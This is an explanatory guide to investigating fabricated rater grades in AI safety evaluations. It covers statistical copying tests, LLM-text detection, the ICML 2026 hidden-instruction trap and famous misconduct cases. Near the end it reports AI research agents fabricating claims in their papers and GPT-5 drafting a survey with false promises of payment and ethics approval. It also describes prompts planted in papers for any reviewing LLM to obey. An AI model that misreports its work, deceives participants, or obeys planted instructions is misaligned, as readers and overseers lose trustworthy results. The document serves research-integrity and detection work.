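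B could still be honest. Suppose most of the 20 responses open with a refusal and give dangerous instructions further down. An LLM grader might put too much weight on the refusal, and so might a tired person who stops reading after the first paragraph. B might also take the rubric more literally than the other raters, as the LLM does.

The investigator can look for errors that such habits don't explain. If B also repeats the LLM's mistakes on short responses with no refusal, careless reading becomes a weaker explanation. The investigator can also have several LLMs grade the responses. Errors that they all make probably come from misleading responses or the rubric, while errors that only one makes are more distinctive. If B repeats 9 of the 10 errors unique to one LLM but few of those unique to the others, B probably used that LLM or saw its grades in a pre-filled form.

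### Detecting LLM text in rationales

Written rationales give the investigator more evidence, but text detectors are not reliable enough to settle a case. In 2023, the commercial detector GPTZero recognized only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had generated with ChatGPT. Detectors and LLMs have both changed since, but *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more recent research and concluded that it is not yet feasible to reliably tell human from LLM-assisted answers in crowdsourced text. Detectors do much worse on kinds of text they weren't built for, and text that a person and an LLM wrote together is harder still. Short text, such as a rationale of eight or ten words, is also difficult to classify.

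A detector built for one task can do much better. The one that Veselovsky and colleagues trained on summaries of the same 16 abstracts was right 97 to 99% of the time in tests. It also flagged none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. But with only five summaries, a detector that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still have a 13% chance of flagging none of them.

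The follow-up on Prolific gives a rough idea of how common false positives might be. The software flagged 55% of summaries by workers who had copied text and 9% of summaries by workers who hadn't. If everyone in the second group wrote their own summary, the false positive rate was 9%, and an honest rater with 200 rationales could expect about 18 false flags. If some of those workers used an LLM, the true rate was lower.

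Rationales by non-native writers need particular care. Someone who thinks through a grade in Spanish and translates the reason with an AI tool has judged the item, even though software produced the English sentence, and so has someone who uses a grammar checker. OpenAI's contractors may break a rule by using these tools, but raters elsewhere may have no such rule. A detector's published error rate may not apply to people who write differently from the people it was tested on. Before using a detector, an investigator could test it on rationales that similar writers wrote under supervision. Even if it wrongly flagged none of 50, its false-positive rate for those writers could be as high as 6%.

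People's impressions can be wrong too. Two researchers working with Xu and Malkin independently judged whether survey answers looked LLM-written. Together they missed 11 of the 46 people flagged by the copying and self-report evidence, and suspected six others. Most of those they wrongly suspected came from Prolific, where few participants showed any other sign of using an LLM.

Speed is no better as a sign of LLM use. Of 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen LLM use in their data, 28 had relied on unusually fast work to detect it. But in Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected LLM users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. A normal grading time therefore doesn't rule out that B used an LLM.

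The best textual evidence is usually a specific detail. One participant pasted in text that included "Ask ChatGPT", a phrase from the chatbot's interface, and deleted those words before submitting. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, used text detectors only to decide which of its 2026 papers and reviews to check. It said it would act only if its senior reviewers found concrete evidence, such as invented references or false claims.

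### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

The organizers of another machine learning conference, ICML 2026, found a way to detect LLM use without judging writing style. They hid instructions to LLMs in the papers they sent to reviewers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). Some reviewers had agreed to a policy that banned LLMs entirely, and others could use them to help understand papers and polish their reviews. The organizers did not assign the ban to anyone who had strongly preferred the other policy, and they took action only against reviewers under the ban.

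For each paper, the organizers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and added a hidden instruction telling any LLM that read the file to include both in its review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most LLMs followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. A review containing both phrases was therefore strong evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to an LLM.

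An honest reviewer would trigger a false alarm only by using both of the phrases drawn for that paper. Suppose a review contains five phrases from the list. Those five phrases form 10 of the roughly 14 billion possible pairs, so the chance that one of them is the paper's pair is about 1 in 1.4 billion. The conference had roughly 80,000 reviews. If all of them were honest and contained five phrases each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 1 in 18,000. Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging at least one review under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

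This error rate hardly depends on how people write, unlike a text detector's. The organizers chose the phrases at random, so reviewers with formulaic or non-native English are hardly more likely to be wrongly flagged. The organizers also had a person read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and was only mentioning it.

The original version of Agarwal and colleagues' post said that the 497 rejected papers belonged to 506 "reciprocal reviewers", the people designated to review in connection with a submitted paper. A correction in March 2026 explained that only 398 of the 506 had that role for a paper still under consideration. The figures count different things:

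| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 795 | Flagged reviews, about 1% of all reviews |
| 506 | Reviewers who wrote the flagged reviews |
| 398 | Those of the 506 who were reciprocal reviewers for a paper still under consideration |
| 108 | The rest of the 506 |
| 497 | Papers the organizers rejected because of the 398 |
| 51 | Those of the 506 with flags on more than half of their reviews |

The organizers deleted all 795 reviews, along with every other review by the 51 reviewers. The 1% is a minimum for LLM use under the ban, because the organizers expected to catch only the most careless cases. It is also a share of all reviews, including those by reviewers who were not under the ban, while the 795 came only from reviewers who were.

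The low error rate accounts only for reviews flagged by coincidence. It supports the claim that a reviewer used an LLM at some point, and Agarwal and colleagues say they make no judgement about the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A flagged reviewer might have read the paper carefully and used an LLM only to write up their opinion. The penalty may also have affected co-authors who didn't know about the LLM use.

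Other researchers object to hidden instructions in principle. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports complaints about a similar effort at NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, argued that setting a trap that assumes bad faith damages the trust that peer review depends on. He had initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. Another reviewer, Sara Atito, found the same instruction in all four papers she was assigned and called the method a "poor mechanism" that leaves peer review's bigger problems unsolved. Nihar Shah said that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for the ICML effort, but he led it and so is not a neutral judge.

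The NeurIPS instructions also seem to be weaker evidence. The Transmitter quotes phrases from them such as "The claims of the paper", which an honest reviewer might easily write. If the organizers used the same ordinary phrases for every paper, ICML's error rate would not apply to the NeurIPS instructions.

The ICML method could be adapted to grades without text. Suppose an evaluator adds ten extra responses to the invented study, each with a hidden instruction to give a severity score that the evaluator has drawn at random from 1 to 5. A rater who judges the responses has a 20% chance of matching each random score, regardless of their grading habits, and about a 1 in 13,000 chance of matching at least eight of the ten. The evaluator would have to leave those ten responses out of the results and should tell raters beforehand that LLM use is banned and that the study includes checks for it.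 The hidden instructions have to be in place before grading starts, so the method can't help with grades already published.

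## Re-grading a sample and confirming that the raters exist

Most of the checks so far work only if false grades left traces in the records. An investigator can test the grades more directly by having new people grade some of the same items. The investigator can also ask the original raters, through someone who will keep their names private, whether they did the work.

### The Marc Hauser case

New graders helped expose one of the best-documented cases of false grading in science. Marc Hauser, a psychology professor at Harvard, studied whether monkeys notice patterns in sounds. His lab filmed monkeys while playing sounds to them. People then watched the videos and coded each trial, for example by marking whether the monkey had responded, much as graders label a chatbot's response harmful or not harmful.

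Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012) describes a false agreement figure. It reports the conclusions of the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct investigations in federally funded health research. In early drafts of a paper on whether monkeys can learn grammatical patterns, Hauser wrote that "two blind observers" had coded the trials and a third had resolved their differences, but he had done all the coding for one experiment himself. A later draft dropped the blind observers and gave inter-observer reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.90, although one of the experiments had only one observer. Nobody could have spotted the false figure from its size, because 0.85 is an ordinary level of agreement. Hauser and his collaborators corrected the paper and recoded some of the data before it was published in 2007.

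Another finding concerns an unpublished experiment with rhesus monkeys. A research assistant coded the trials, but he and Hauser agreed that the procedure had been wrong. Hauser then recoded all 201 trials, and the assistant coded a subset as a reliability check. Hauser's codes differed from the originals in 36 cases, and 29 of those differences favoured his hypothesis, which made the result statistically significant. If honest differences were equally likely to go either way, 29 or more of the 36 would favour the hypothesis about once in 6,400 times.

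If that comparison covered all 201 trials, the two sets of codes matched on 82% of them, which would be acceptable in many studies. The direction of the differences was much more informative than their number, but it can't show intent, because a coder who knows which sound the monkey heard may favour a hypothesis without meaning to. ORI nevertheless concluded that Hauser had falsely changed the results.

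Harvard Magazine's *Investigation of Marc Hauser's lab; misconduct finding; and its aftermath* describes how colleagues uncovered the problem, apparently in the same experiment. A second research assistant analysing the results noticed that the first assistant's codes showed no reaction to the change in pattern, while Hauser's showed a clear one. Hauser resisted a request to have a third person code the data. The second assistant and a graduate student then watched the tapes without his permission and coded them separately. Both concluded that the experiment had failed and found that Hauser had marked head turns where the monkey hadn't moved.

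This account comes from one former assistant's statement to Harvard's investigators, which the Chronicle of Higher Education obtained and Language Log's *More details on the Marc Hauser case* quotes at length. ORI's findings are broadly consistent with it. Comparing the two sets of codes showed that someone was wrong, but the tapes were needed to identify who.

ORI also found that Hauser had falsified codes in two other unpublished experiments and had fabricated half the data in a graph in a 2002 paper, which showed responses to sounds the monkeys had never heard. The study had 14 monkeys, but the bars for that half added up to 16, so checking the totals could have raised suspicion years earlier. Two papers from 2007 contained false statements about methods or results, although Hauser and a co-author later replicated both experiments.

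In 2010, Harvard found Hauser "solely responsible" for eight instances of misconduct, and he resigned the following year. He had told collaborators that some of his coding was wrong, but in his settlement with ORI he neither admitted nor denied misconduct. He accepted three years of supervision for any research funded by the US Public Health Service. According to Associated Press' *Feds* (2012), he had "fundamental differences" with the findings but acknowledged making mistakes.

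### How to run a blind re-grade

Hauser's colleagues had to work without permission. An investigator who has access to the records can plan the re-grade properly:

1. Draw items at random from the full list in the assignment logs, including any that the researchers dropped before publication.
2. Give the new raters the original materials, meaning the saved response, the user's request and the version of the rubric that applied at the time. Asking the chatbot again may produce a different response.
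3. Recruit at least two raters from outside the team who haven't seen the earlier grades and don't know whose work is in doubt. They should work separately.
4. Decide in advance how much disagreement with the original grades would be unusual, based on how often the new raters disagree with each other.

The sample should include every kind of grade. In *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, a second coder watched only the trials in which the experimenter thought a chimpanzee had performed the target action. The experimenter had credited three chimpanzees with the action, but the coder credited only one. The researchers reported this openly, and the design was reasonable because the experimenter had already handed out rewards. But this check can't find actions that the experimenter missed. An investigator who re-graded only the responses B labelled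 harmful would likewise miss the threats B had overlooked.

How much honest raters disagree also varies between questions in the same study. For *A first exploratory comparison of the behaviour of wolves*, a coder who didn't know the hypothesis re-coded 10% of the videos of one task and 25% of another. In the first task, kappa was 1.00 for aggressive behaviour but 0.65 for fearful behaviour. The investigator therefore needs a separate comparison for each type of grade. The new raters should come from outside the team because, according to *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, research groups can drift into shared biases when coding.

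In another version of the invented study, suppose new raters E and F grade 60 random responses. F disagrees with E on 8 of them, and B disagrees with E on 21. B alone disagrees with E on 17 responses, F alone on 4, and both on another 4. If B had graded as well as F, the 21 responses where only one of B and F disagrees with E should split about evenly between them. B would be the one disagreeing on 17 or more of those 21 only about once in 280 times.

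That would make B's labels unreliable, but B might still have graded every response, either carelessly or with a different reading of the rubric. A re-grade can also miss fabricated grades that happen to be accurate. If B had copied from a careful colleague or pasted in a good LLM's verdicts, B's labels would match the new ones well. To look for copying, the investigator can use the new labels as reference labels in the shared-error test.

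### How many records to re-grade

If a share p of the records is fabricated and the investigator draws n at random, the chance of including at least one fabricated record is:

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If 10% of the records are fabricated, a random sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.9<sup>29</sup> is about 0.047. If 5% are fabricated, the sample needs 59 records. This formula assumes a very large set of records. If there are only 200, a sample of 27 is enough at the 10% rate and 51 at the 5% rate.

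But a sample can include a fabricated record without exposing it, because invented labels often match the correct ones by luck and honest raters sometimes disagree. Suppose honest raters disagree on 13% of responses, as E and F did. Invented labels with the same mix of "harmful" and "not harmful" as A's and B's would disagree with an honest rater on about 34%. A sample of 29 with three invented labels should then contain about 4.4 disagreements, which is too close to the 3.8 expected from all-honest labels to tell the two apart.

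The right-hand column below gives the approximate number of records needed for an 80% chance of noticing the extra disagreement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Share of labels that are invented | Records needed to include one (95% chance) | Records needed to notice the difference (80% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 21 |
| 50% | 5 | 75 |
| 20% | 14 | 430 |
| 10% | 29 | 1,700 |
| 5% | 59 | 6,500 |

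These figures hold only if the investigator knows the honest rate exactly, so the real numbers would be somewhat higher. Even re-grading all 200 of B's labels would reliably reveal fabrication only if B had made up about 30% of them or more. A re-grade therefore works well for catching a rater who never did the work but would often miss one who filled in a few gaps.

An investigator can improve the odds of detecting invented labels by sampling within batches. If B stopped grading after item 150 and invented the rest, only 25% of the labels in a random sample from the whole set would be invented, but every label in a sample from the last 50 would be, and about 21 records should be enough. Severity scores are harder to match by luck than labels. The new raters can also compare B's rationales with the responses after recording their own grades.

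### Re-scoring recorded interviews

Drug trials have used independent re-scoring on a much larger scale. In trials of antidepressants, clinicians interview patients and score ten symptoms from 0 to 6 on the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale. *Audio-digital recordings for surveillance in clinical trials of major depressive disorder* (Targum and Catania, 2019) analysed 3,736 interviews from five such trials. The clinicians used a digital pen that recorded the conversation and copied their written notes. A company assigned the recordings at random to raters elsewhere, who listened to the interview and read the notes but didn't know the clinician's scores, the clinic or which visit it was.

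The two sets of total scores agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.947. They differed by more than 6 points in 249 interviews (6.7%), usually because the clinician had not followed the scoring rules or had kept the interview too short. Most of the clinicians who often differed from the remote raters improved after coaching by telephone, but three who did not were removed from the trials. The remote raters scored interviews from both the start and the end of the trial for 215 patients. For 196 of these patients (91.2%), the remote raters' and clinicians' scores led to the same conclusion about whether the patient had responded to treatment.

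Agreement was weaker at the screening visit, where the correlation was 0.749 and 11.5% of the totals differed by more than 6 points. This was partly because patients had to be fairly ill to enter a trial, so their scores varied less. The clinicians also scored patants about one point higher than the remote raters did at that visit. Some clinicians may have inflated scores to get patients into the trial, but they also scored the most severely ill patients higher at later visits, when they had no such incentive. Targum and Catania worked for Bracket, which sold this kind of monitoring. Raters who know that someone may listen also probably take more care.

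Re-scoring is simpler for an AI evaluation because the saved response contains everything the first rater was supposed to judge. But unlike a recorded interview, which proves that the interview took place, a saved chatbot response doesn't prove that B read it. The closest equivalent would be a recording of B's screen during grading, which would need B's consent and would also help detect copied grades and LLM use. In schizophrenia trials, monitoring that included giving reviewers access to recordings was associated with far fewer identical ratings.

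### Planted items and hidden repeats

Before grading starts, evaluators can add a check by mixing planted items, whose correct answers are already known, in with the real ones. Suppose the coordinator adds 20 responses to the invented study, half of them plainly harmful and half plainly harmless. A rater who clicked at random would get at least 18 right only about once in 5,000 times, and one who labelled everything "not harmful" would get 10. The planted items need to include enough harmful ones for this to work, although raters may notice the check if they see a sudden run of obvious threats.

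A hidden repeat is a real item that appears twice, far enough apart that the rater is unlikely to remember it. Repeats can expose invented scores. If B invented severity scores at random with the mix described earlier (mostly 1s and 2s), the two scores for the same response would match only about 30% of the time. Repeats also measure how consistently each rater scores the same item, which limits how closely two honest raters can agree.

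| What B did | Planted items | Hidden repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked at random | Should catch it | Should catch it, especially in severity scores |
| Gave everything the same grade | Catch it if the right answers vary | Miss it, because B is perfectly consistent |
| Copied A's grades | Miss it if A answered correctly | May show B changing labels on the same repeats as A |
| Entered an LLM's verdicts | Miss it if the LLM answers correctly | Often miss it, since LLMs can be very consistent |

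Planted items can detect copying much better if the coordinator gives A and B slightly different versions of the same item, with a clear threat in A's version and none in B's. If B labels several of these harmless versions "harmful", matching A each time, the rubric and shared training don't explain the matches well. The coordinator should leave these items out of the results and tell raters in advance that the study contains quality checks.

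These checks don't work against a researcher who invents the grades and knows where the checks are. Someone outside the team should choose the planted items and repeats, and withhold the answers until the researchers have handed over the grades.

### Confirming that the raters took part

Documents that a researcher supplies aren't enough to show that other people took part in a study. In November 2024, a doctoral student at MIT posted a paper on how an AI tool had affected researchers at a large materials company. On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the research itself. It had asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the site where the student had posted it. MIT did not publish the results of its internal review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy, or say exactly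 what was wrong.

Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the paper by the student, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, knew of only two US materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and thought it odd that neither had boasted about such a valuable tool. He wrote to two of the student's professors in January 2025. Both companies later told the reporters that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers.

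Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real, but that he had faked a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. He did not respond to the reporters. Corning had complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization about the web address corningresearch.com, and the organization found that he had apparently registered it. Dugan and Lahart don't report that anyone used the address to deceive his professors, but it could make an email seem to come from Corning. The reporters also compared two drafts and found that the number of teams in the study had fallen from 421 to 221 in five months.

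An investigator should get documents and contact details from someone other than the researcher. Broockman and colleagues did this in the LaCour case by contacting the survey firm themselves.

People checking that the raters exist don't need to learn their names. Someone who grades advice on biological weapons may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and crowdworkers usually expect to. A third party, such as a university's research integrity office or an outside auditor, can receive the names in confidence and report only how many different people took part and whether their accounts fit the records.

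The third party can start with contracts and payments. If a staffing firm supplied B, the firm should have its own copy of the contract, dated before the grading began. The finance department or grading platform can confirm that it paid B and check whether it paid A and B into the same account, which might mean that one person did both jobs. For crowdworkers, the platform can confirm that an account completed the task without revealing the account's owner.

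Ethics approval is worth checking with the board that supposedly gave it, since the board can confirm the approval number, the date and what the researchers said they would do. But missing approval is only weak evidence of fabrication, because some institutions don't require it when staff or contractors only grade text.

Speaking to the raters is usually the best check. The third party should find their contact details independently, for instance through an employer's switchboard or the platform's messaging system, and speak to them without the researchers present. Open questions are a good way to begin, such as what they graded, roughly how many items, and whether they discussed any of them. If a rater remembers grading 40 responses but the paper credits them with 200, the payment and assignment logs may show which number is right. People forget details and change jobs, so a vague answer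 or an unanswered email is only weak evidence of fabrication.

### Studies run by AI research agents

AI systems that do research and write papers on their own also report work they did not do. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared 144 AI-written papers with their code and classed 21.2% of 6,978 claims as fabricated. They counted any mismatch between a paper and its code or the code's results, not only made-up numbers. One paper defined a success rate as the share of attempts that reached a goal, but its code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. Of 54 conference submissions with an AI as the main author, 70.4% contained at least one fabrication. The share of claims classed as fabricated ranged from 0.4% to 53.6% across sources.

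The figures depend on what counts as fabrication. In the benchmark that *Beyond fabrication* examined, an LLM judge passed only 21 of 135 papers on integrity. The benchmark's creators attributed most failures to agents claiming work they never did or reporting numbers that contradicted the records. But when people labelled a sample of the numbers, they found that about four in five of the unsupported ones were misattributed rather than invented. In a sample of 30 papers, a different LLM judge passed twice as many as the first judge did.

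None of these findings is about invented human studies. Chen and colleagues don't list made-up raters or participants among the common reasons for fabrication. Their method compares papers with code, so if an agent invented a human study and left no code for it, the results would probably count as unverifiable, like 28.8% of the claims they checked. The papers in *Beyond fabrication* were about subjects such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, which rarely need human grades. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report integrity problems among 166 papers by their automated system, which they had restricted to experiments that needed no human annotation.

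In *Research Robots*, Tekofsky describes a test in which several AI agents, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents recruited 39 real participants but accidentally left out the experimental condition. They made up most of the email addresses they used for recruitment, and GPT-5 drafted, but never sent, a survey that falsely promised payment and an ethics review board. These are older models, and Tekofsky doesn't report any invented participants.

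An agent might invent raters if it had to report human grades and couldn't get any. Chen and colleagues found that the most common kind of data fabrication was using mock data in place of the real data described in the paper. If an agent ran the grading or compiled the results, a person should contact the raters directly, because the agent could have written the contracts, the approval number and the rationales as well as the grades.

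## Weighing the evidence and deciding what to report

An investigator who has run these checks usually has several flags and a few missing records, but no confession. The probability that a flag indicates fabrication depends first on how common fabrication is.

### Why a flag is not a finding

Suppose 1% of raters fabricate their grades, and a test flags 80% of fabricators and 5% of honest raters. Among 10,000 raters, 100 fabricate, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest raters. Only 80 of the 575 flagged raters, or about 14%, fabricated their grades.

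Nobody knows the true rate of fabrication, and the answer changes a lot with it:

| Share of raters who fabricate | Chance that a flagged rater fabricated |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% |

The 5% false-positive rate is often a guess too, because it depends on assumptions about how honest raters behave. If hard items make the test flag 15% of honest raters, the 14% falls to 5%.

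A separate reason for suspicion makes a flag more convincing. Suppose a colleague had already complained that B wasn't reading the responses, and one in five such complaints turns out to be true. The same flag would then make it 80% likely that B fabricated grades. But the complaint adds nothing if it was based on the test result.

### Testing many pairs

Forty raters form 780 pairs. An investigator who flags every pair whose result would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times should expect about 0.8 false alarms even if all forty raters are honest. If the pairs were statistically independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 54%.

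The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. With 780 pairs, the investigator can keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% by flagging a pair only if its probability is below 0.05/780, or about 1 in 15,600. This works even though the pairs overlap, but the stricter threshold misses more real copying. A permutation test also needs enough shuffles to reach the threshold, since the smallest probability it can give with 10,000 shuffles is about 1 in 10,000.

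The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. The investigator ranks the 780 probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/780, and flags every pair up to and including that one. For the tenth pair, the limit is about 0.00064. On average, no more than 5% of the flags should be false alarms, provided the pairs don't depend on each other in unusual ways. The investigator can use the flags to decide whose logs to read first, but they aren't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

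Suppose A and B had stood out only after a search through 40 raters. The K-index gave a probability of about 1 in 3,800 for their shared errors. Testing every pair in both directions takes 1,560 comparisons, so we would expect about 0.4 of them to look this extreme by chance. The shared-error test's probability of 1 in 6 billion would still be very small after correcting for the number of comparisons, but that test assumes that the items are equally hard.

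The investigator should count every test they tried, including those that found nothing. Alternatively, they can search for suspicious pairs using half the items, then test only those pairs on the other half. If the search finds five pairs, the second stage needs a correction for five comparisons instead of 780. Splitting the items guards only against chance, because a flawed rubric would affect both halves.

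### Flags that share a cause

Suppose the flagged rater in the first example also fails a second test with the same error rates. If honest raters' results on the two tests are unrelated, the chance that this rater fabricated grades rises from 14% to 72%. But if 50% of the honest raters and 90% of the fabricators who fail the first test also fail the second, the chance rises only to 23%.

This kind of overlap is normal. A and B's kappa, omega and shared errors all come from the same 400 labels, so multiplying the three probabilities would count the same matches several times. Flags from different records can also overlap, because an honest rater in a hurry may log short working times and paste the same rationale under many responses.

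Even when two tests are independent, multiplying their probabilities exaggerates the evidence. If they give 0.01 and 0.02, the product is 0.0002, but the chance of getting a product that small is about 0.0019, nearly ten times higher. R. A. Fisher devised the standard way to calculate this. Error Statistics' *Who ya gonna call for statistical Fraudbusting* (2014) quotes the statistician Richard Gill on Fisher's 1930s re-analysis of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments, where the data fitted the theory too well "again and again". Evidence can legitimately accumulate like this across separate experiments, but not across several statistics from one spreadsheet.

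### What each kind of evidence supports

The investigator can reach any of four conclusions, which need different evidence. The examples are from the invented study.

| Conclusion | Evidence that could support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The paper contains a reporting error | The reported agreement is impossible for 200 items | Whether the grades are real |
| A and B did not grade independently | The logs show B opening A's sheet before entering labels that match it | Whether B also judged the responses, and whether anyone meant to mislead |
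| Nobody can establish where B's grades came from | There is no assignment, payment or upload record, and nobody can contact B | Whether B did the work and the records are lost |
| Someone deliberately fabricated B's grades | B says they graded nothing, and the file history and emails show another person making up the labels | Who else knew |

Statistics alone can establish the first conclusion. They can make the second very likely, but only if the investigator has accounted for the innocent causes of close agreement. The third and fourth need records or witnesses.

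Different kinds of evidence are more convincing together because an innocent cause of one often can't explain the others. Hard items might explain why A and B made the same errors, but not a log entry of B opening A's sheet. The investigator should still look for a single innocent explanation for all of the evidence. For example, if a coordinator typed up B's paper grades, that would explain identical timestamps, the lack of edits under B's name and the missing login.

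### Whether to call it fabrication

Heathers (2025) writes in *An Introduction to Forensic Metascience* that forensic checks are designed to "modify trust" by testing whether research is consistent, not to find fraud, which is "simply the loudest consequence" of such work. An impossible mean is a reason to trust a paper less, whatever the cause, and readers can act on it without knowing anyone's motives. Motulsky notes in *Book Review* that Heathers also warns against treating an inconsistency as automatic proof of misconduct.

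FitzGerald, in *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud*, argues for a similar separation in medical research. Most readers want to know whether they can believe the data, and journals could tell them fairly quickly. Deciding whether anyone committed fraud is harder and usually takes years. FitzGerald would leave that to the employer, who has duties to both the accused and the whistleblower.

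The case for naming fabrication is that milder words can also mislead. If a report mentions only "data problems" when someone invented the grades, readers won't know to check that person's other work, and innocent co-authors may remain under suspicion. After checking the raw data, Simonsohn called the Sanna and Smeesters cases fraud in drafts of his paper. Waiting for the employer also has drawbacks. FitzGerald says institutions may have money and reputation at stake, and that the Karolinska Institute and Stanford University revised their initial conclusions only after journalists pressed them.

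Heathers's approach seems right for statistical checks, which rarely identify a cause. But once records or witnesses have ruled out the innocent explanations, it is accurate to call the grades "fabricated", and a report should do so. Saying who fabricated them, and whether they meant to deceive, requires evidence about that person.

### The dispute between Francesca Gino and Data Colada

In 2021, Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons, who write the blog Data Colada, gave Harvard Business School a report alleging fraud in four studies co-written by Francesca Gino, a professor there. They published their evidence in June 2023, after Harvard had investigated.

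The first post, *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023), is about an experiment with 101 people that tested whether signing an honesty pledge at the top of a form, instead of the bottom, makes people more honest. The spreadsheet was sorted by experimental group and participant number, except for eight rows that were duplicated or out of order. Those eight rows showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

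An Excel file also records the order in which Excel calculates formulas, and a row that someone moves keeps its old place in that order. Participant 7's row was in the group that signed at the bottom, but in the record it came between participants 3 and 10 in the control group. The bloggers concluded that someone had moved rows between groups by hand. They also reported a row that had apparently moved within its own group, which didn't affect the results, and acknowledged that they might not fully understand the record.

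Data Colada could not see the original survey files that Harvard had access to, but expected them to prove or disprove the allegations for three of the papers. Exhibits in the later lawsuit showed that a forensic firm had compared earlier and final data files from all four studies. Data Colada reports that in every case the final versions supported the predicted results more strongly than the earlier ones.

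Gino denies the allegations. She sued Harvard and the bloggers in August 2023, and *What Francesca Gino's Harvard Lawsuit Says About Data Colada's Fraud Allegations* (Poets&Quants, 2023) describes how she responded in the lawsuit to the specific charges in the posts. In September 2024, Judge Myong Joun dismissed her defamation claims against both because she failed to make a plausible case, according to *Judge Dismisses Francesca Gino's Defamation Claims Against Harvard & Data Colada* (Byrne, 2024).

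That ruling did not settle whether the data were false. While waiting for it, Data Colada explained that "facts start mattering" at discovery, the stage when each side has to hand over evidence. The claims against the bloggers never reached that stage.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. On 2 November 2026, Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of her claims, including breach of contract. He wrote that Harvard's decision had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis", but emphasized that he was not deciding whether Gino had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). He asked only whether a reasonable jury could find that Harvard had acted dishonestly, without a reasonable basis or against its own procedures (Chen, 2026, *Federal Judge Sides With Harvard, Ends Francesca Gino's Tenure Lawsuit*).

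Later that month, Gino asked Joun to reconsider the contract claim, arguing that he had applied the wrong legal standard. She also says that Harvard's finding on a 2020 study relied on a timeline of computer files that both forensic experts, including Harvard's own, disputed. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, reported on 30 November that the court had not entered a final judgment. It had also not decided Harvard's own defamation claim, which alleges that she gave the university a falsified dataset in her defence. An accurate summary at that date would be that Harvard found misconduct, Gino denied it, and the court had not decided who was right.

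### What to do, and in what order

An investigator who has serious doubts about a set of grades should take these steps in order:

1. Preserve the records. Save untouched copies of the files and logs before contacting anyone. Keep Excel files in their original format, because exporting them as plain text would destroy the calculation record that the bloggers used.
2. Ask a neutral question, such as "How did the second rater receive the responses and return the labels?"
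3. Allow a reply. Send the people concerned the calculations and the data behind them, with enough time to check both.
4. Have new raters re-grade the items blind.
5. Correct the result. This doesn't have to wait for a decision about blame. If a company has already released a model on the strength of the result, the people relying on it should hear about the problem quickly.
6. Refer any question of misconduct to someone with the power to investigate it, such as a university's research integrity office or the staffing firm that employed the rater.

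Data Colada describes a case that followed much of this order, involving the psychology paper whose data file contained decimals and negative numbers. The reader who noticed them took his concerns to the journal's editor, who asked the author to explain. The explanations were implausible and couldn't account for the anomalies, and the paper was retracted.

Data Colada's *Policy on Soliciting Feedback From Authors* promises to send researchers a draft seven days before a post appears and to link to any response. The bloggers did not do this for Gino, partly because Harvard had presumably vetted the claims and retraction requests had already gone out. The first person to question a set of grades has no earlier investigation to rely on. Seven days may be too short for a rater who has to find a statistician to check a shared-error test.

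The last step is awkward when a company has graded its own model. FitzGerald says companies should investigate their own scientists, but he also compares institutions that investigate themselves in secret to churches that treated abuse as an internal matter. An outside auditor who can see the logs and publish a conclusion would be a better choice.

### Recalculating the result

The next step is to check whether the safety claim holds without the suspect grades. Suppose neither rater's labels are usable for 40 of the 200 invented responses, and 30 of the other 160 are harmful. If none of the 40 is harmful, the harmfulness rate is 30/200, or 15%. If all 40 are harmful, it is 70/200, or 35%. Assuming the remaining labels are correct, the true rate for the 200 responses lies between these bounds.

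Dropping the 40 responses with unusable labels gives a rate of 30/160, or about 19%. This is a fair estimate for all 200 only if the 40 resemble the rest. If the unusable labels all came from the last batch, and that batch contained the most dangerous requests, 19% would be too low.

The bounds may settle the original claim. If the older model gave harmful answers 40% of the time on the same requests, the new one did better even in the worst case. If the older model's rate was 22%, the remaining grades can't show which model is safer.

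Re-grading narrows the range. If new raters have time for only 20 of the 40 responses and find 3 harmful, the bounds become 33/200 and 53/200, or 16.5% and 26.5%. If they grade all 40 and find 6 harmful, the rate is 18%.

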